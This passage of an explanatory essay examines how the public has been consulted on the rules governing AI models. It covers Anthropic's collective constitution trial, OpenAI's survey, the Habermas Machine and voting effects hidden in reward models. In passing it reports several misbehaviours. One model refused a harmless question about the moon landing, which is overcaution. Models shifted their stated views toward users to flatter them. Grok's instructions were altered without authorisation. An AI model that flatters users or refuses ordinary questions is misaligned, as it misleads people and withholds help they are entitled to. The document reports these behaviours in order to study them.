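2. **What to collect.** Participants voted on short statements on a website called Polis, and could add their own after 30 votes. The researchers wrote the first 21 statements as examples and based seven of them on Anthropic's existing principles.
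3. **What to filter out.** Participants submitted 1,127 statements. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, insults and anything irrelevant, which left 275. They treated "The AI should report illegal activity" as irrelevant because their model couldn't report anything. Some later AI systems can send emails, so the same statement would now matter a great deal.
4. **How to combine the votes.** Software sorted the participants into two groups that tended to vote alike. For each statement, the researchers multiplied the estimated share of one group that agreed by the share of the other. They kept statements that scored at least about 0.72, which takes 85% support in each group if both like a statement equally. They chose this cut-off because it left 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own list.
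5. **How to write the rules.** "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". The researchers also merged similar statements so that no idea counted twice, although Anthropic's list used the word "harmless" six times.
6. **How to train the system.** They trained two models that differed only in their constitution, one with the public's principles and one with Anthropic's.
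7. **What to check.** They used standard tests of ability and bias, and asked people to compare the two models' answers. They had no direct way to measure whether either model followed its principles.

The two constitutions shared about half their ideas. The public's version put more weight on objectivity and on access for disabled people, and more of its principles described what the AI should do than what it should avoid. The model trained on it showed less social bias than the model trained on the other constitution on all nine dimensions of one test, and was about as good at language and mathematics. When the researchers asked whether the moon landing was faked, the model trained on the public's version explained the evidence that it was real, while the other model refused to answer.

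The public's model also reflected Americans' political opinions slightly less well than the company's did, by two or three percentage points for every group from very conservative to very liberal. Huang and colleagues think this is because the public's model more often gave no opinion. People's own beliefs can therefore differ from what they want an AI system to say. Ruth might oppose assisted dying and still not want the assistant to argue against it.

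The trial's constitution didn't say what to do when its principles conflict, so the model had to work that out. A year later, according to *C3AI* (2025), researchers had still not investigated how closely a model trained this way follows any particular principle in its constitution.

### What happens to divisive statements

Suppose the 99 use the same formula to write rules for their assistant. The two groups are the 59 who prefer T to the ban and the 40 who prefer the ban:

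| Proposed rule | Support among the 59 | Support among the 40 | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tell patients the truth about their prognosis | 57 | 38 | 0.92 | Kept |
| Help anyone in lasting unbearable suffering to die, if they ask | 35 | 2 | 0.03 | Dropped |
| Never help anyone to die | 6 | 36 | 0.09 | Dropped |

Dropping both of the last two rules doesn't make the assistant neutral. When Nadia asks for help, it must either open the drug cabinet or keep it locked, and whoever writes its other rules will decide which.

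In *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, Caputo (2026) objects that Anthropic's trial was a kind of majority rule, because the chosen principles would govern the model even when people who rejected them were using it. That is true, but a principle needed far more than a bare majority to be included. The stronger objection is that the trial left out principles that divided the two groups of Americans, who disagreed, for example, about whether AI should prioritise the needs of marginalised communities and whether it should put the common good before individual rights. A developer could most use the public's guidance on questions like these, and a rule that selects for consensus gives it none.

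Huang and colleagues could reply that such statements were unusual. On their scale, where 0 means everyone voted the same way and 1 means an even split, the median statement scored 0.25. But it is easy to agree that an AI should be respectful, and we learn little from that agreement about what people would want it to do for Nadia.

### OpenAI's grants and its survey

In May 2023 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, offered ten grants of $100,000 for experiments in democratic input. It said the results weren't meant to be binding, at least for now. One of the winning teams, from the University of Washington, asked the public about cases instead of principles. According to Caputo, the team started with real questions from an online legal advice forum and asked legal experts which details would change their view of a good answer. An AI model then wrote versions of each case with those details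 changed, and members of the public judged possible responses.

This method would suit the 99, because people who can't agree on a principle may still agree about a case. They could start with Nadia's request and then vary her age, her illness and whether her family stands to inherit. But someone has to choose which details to vary, and if nobody thinks to include loneliness, the answers will provide no guidance about lonely patients.

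OpenAI set up a team in 2024 to build on the grants. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports on a survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries. All of them could read English, and about a third lived in the United States. Each participant ranked four possible answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects and explained the rankings. OpenAI then had one of its models rank the same answers according to the Model Spec, the company's published rules for how its models should behave.

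People agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. They disagreed most about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80% figure measures agreement with how one model applied the rules, so it is weaker support for the rules themselves than it seems. As OpenAI acknowledges, that model had already trained on data about human preferences, which probably influenced how it applied them.

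Researchers and AI models turned the disagreements into proposed changes, and OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted some, deferred others and rejected the rest. The company had a reasonable argument for not simply following the survey. Someone who ranks four answers to a single political question has no reason to consider what would happen if a campaign used the same model to send tailored messages to millions of voters. But OpenAI didn't ask the participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant, and it admits that such an automated process may not provide enough legitimacy.

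### The Habermas Machine

Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and their colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, used AI to help people find a shared position instead of polling them separately. They described their system in *Science* in 2024 and named it after Jürgen Habermas, the German philosopher who thought that norms are valid if everyone affected could accept them in a free and fair discussion. More than 5,000 people in Britain took part in the experiments, typically in groups of about five. The procedure had four steps:

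1. Each member wrote an opinion on a public question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model drafted several statements that the group might endorse.
3. Another model predicted how each member would rank the drafts, and a voting rule combined the predicted rankings to pick a winner.
4. The members criticised the winning draft, and the system revised it in the same way.

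Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. Agreement within groups rose by about eight percentage points, and the revised statements gave the minority's criticisms more weight than the minority's share of the group. This is some evidence that such a system doesn't just write up the majority's view. But the system didn't check facts, so a misinformed group could end up with a well-written but misinformed statement.

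The decisive step is the third, where the AI predicts votes that nobody has cast. If its predictions are worse for people with unusual views, those people have less influence over the drafts that the group sees. The final statement may also be too general to act on. Ruth and Omar could both endorse "We want to relieve suffering and to protect people from pressure", but the assistant still wouldn't know what to do about the cabinet.

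Google DeepMind later published the system's code. The experiments were about British public policy, not rules for Google's AI products.

### How much reached the products

Caputo says that Anthropic and OpenAI have both experimented with democratic deliberation, but neither has fully incorporated the results into its models. He drafted the essay in April 2024, and his evidence is an October 2023 news report that Claude still had its original constitution.

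Since then, companies have adopted some of the results. Anthropic's March 2024 model card for Claude 3 credited the public trial with one added principle, on respect for disability rights. OpenAI promised to include the changes it had adopted from its survey in the next version of the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that public feedback, including deliberate efforts to gather democratic input, has led to many changes since 2024. Caputo's "fully" is still fair, because both companies selected from what the public told them.

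### The vote hidden in ratings

A company that trains its AI system on human ratings combines the raters' values, even if it never consults the public. Raters see two answers to the same question and pick the one they think is better. A second model, called a reward model, learns to predict these choices by giving each answer a score. The company then trains its system to produce high-scoring answers. Each answer gets a single score, even when raters disagree about it.

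In 2023 Anand Siththaranjan, Cassidy Laidlaw and Dylan Hadfield-Menell showed that if the raters want different things and the reward model can't tell them apart, the standard method ranks answers as a Borda count would. Suppose the 99 rate three ways to respond to a dying patient who asks about assisted dying:

- **Explain**: describe what T allows and how to apply.
- **Relief first**: offer better pain relief, and describe T if the patient asks again.
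- **Helpline**: give a telephone number and end the conversation.

The 59 prefer them in that order. The other 40 like Relief first best, then Helpline, then Explain. With two points for a first choice and one for a second, the result is:

| Answer | Points from the 59 | Points from the 40 | Total | Share of comparisons it wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explain | 118 | 0 | 118 | 60% |
| Relief first | 59 | 80 | **139** | 70% |
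| Helpline | 0 | 40 | 40 | 20% |

Relief first gets the highest score, although 59 of the 99 people prefer Explain to it. If the company had never shown them Helpline, Explain would have won by 59 to 40. So the engineers who choose which answers to compare have the same power as a chairwoman who chooses the options on a ballot.

A smaller minority's disagreement can go unnoticed. If 90 people had the first ranking and nine had the second, Explain would win by 180 points to 108, and the nine would get the answer they like least. The reward model would learn only that Explain wins about 91% of its comparisons, which could also happen if all 99 preferred Explain but sometimes clicked the wrong button. Siththaranjan and his colleagues suggested having the reward model estimate a range of scores for each answer, because a wide range could show the company that its raters disagree.

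The match with the Borda count is exact only if raters compare every pair of answers equally often, which real raters don't. The Borda count isn't a bad rule here, since it picks an answer that nobody ranks last. The problem is that nobody chose the rule, and the raters didn't know they were voting. Steingrüber and Baum point out that a procedure can take its input from the people and still be democratic in name only. A knockout bowling tournament would be one example.

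### Agreeing with everyone separately

Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026), in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, argue that the flattery that comes from training on ratings also hides disagreement from the people who most need to see it. An assistant might move towards Ruth's view when she says that assisted dying is killing, and towards Omar's when he says that the ban is cruel. Its conversations taken together would represent both sides well, but neither Ruth nor Omar would have heard the other's case.

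Vishwarupe and colleagues think an AI system should admit when its view is only one of several reasonable ones, point out conflicts between values, and change its position only for good reasons, not because the user insists. In a small test on contested questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o both tended to shift towards the user and did badly at giving principled reasons for doing so. The researchers accept that someone has to decide which reasons count as principled, and that people will disagree about this too.

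Their test concerned ordinary conversations, not trials of public input. But it suggests that a company could adopt the public's rule that an assistant should be impartial, and then undermine that rule by training the assistant on ratings from users who like hearing that they are right.

### Who writes the rules now

In January 2026, Anthropic replaced its list of principles with *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), a long document that explains the company's reasoning. Its lead authors are Amanda Askell and the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, and it also credits several Claude models as authors. Anthropic consulted outside experts in fields such as law, psychology and philosophy, according to ITPro's *What Anthropic's constitution changes mean for the future of Claude*.

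Anthropic's *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* describes discussions the company has held since then with scholars and clergy from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups. Scientific American's *The pope is warning about AI* reports that people who attended meetings in late March said the aim was to help refine the constitution. These groups may notice things a survey would miss, but nobody elected them to speak for the public, and they don't have a vote on the text.

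On its website, Anthropic calls the constitution "the final authority on our vision for Claude". The company intends to revise it, but the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complains in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* that the constitution doesn't specify who must approve a change. He suggests that Anthropic should at least promise to consult Askell and the latest Claude model, and to say so publicly if it overrules either.

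OpenAI says that any employee can propose a change to the Model Spec, that dozens of people have written parts of it, and that staff from several departments approve the final version. OpenAI argues that even a very intelligent model needs such rules, because many questions have no single morally correct answer that everyone can agree on. It also says it doesn't want its models to judge for themselves what benefits humanity, since the company would then be deciding moral questions for everyone. But OpenAI already decides some of these questions when it chooses which rules users can't override.

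Both companies warn that their models don't always behave as the documents describe. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026) says that Claude's outputs may fall short of the constitution's ideals, and OpenAI says that training can lag behind the Model Spec or teach a model something that conflicts with it.

The public has sometimes learned of other companies' rules because something went wrong. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. The company blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions and promised to publish the instructions from then on. That August, Reuters obtained internal rules for Meta's chatbots that permitted romantic conversations with children. Meta's legal, policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved them. Meta said the passages were mistakes and removed them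 after Reuters asked about them. Publishing rules lets people object to them without waiting for a leak, though it doesn't give the public control over them.

### Telling consultation from decision

A company can learn a lot by consulting people and still keep every decision for itself. An outsider can ask several questions to find out which has happened:

- **Did the company promise in advance to follow the result?** OpenAI said that its grant experiments weren't binding.
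- **Did it publish what people told it, including what it rejected?** Huang and colleagues released the public's statements and votes. OpenAI released its survey data and discussed some of the proposals it had turned down.
- **Can anyone trace a rule in a current product back to the public?** Anthropic's principle on disability rights passed this test in 2024.
- **Did the participants approve the final wording?** OpenAI's did not.
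- **Has the public ever won an argument with the company?** It is easy to adopt a proposal that the company already liked.
- **Can the company reverse the change without asking again?** Anthropic and OpenAI both can.

By these standards, the trials at Anthropic and OpenAI were consultations. A consultation can still be sincere, and Huang and colleagues presented theirs as a first attempt with a small sample from one country. Ireland's Citizens' Assembly could also only make recommendations, but a referendum followed, whereas neither company has held a vote it had promised to obey.

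Even a promise to obey a vote may mean little if the conditions are too strict. From 2009 Facebook let its users vote on changes to its policies, and said the result would bind the company if at least 30% of users took part. In 2012 it proposed to end these votes. About 88% of voters were opposed, but fewer than 1% of users had voted, so Facebook went ahead.
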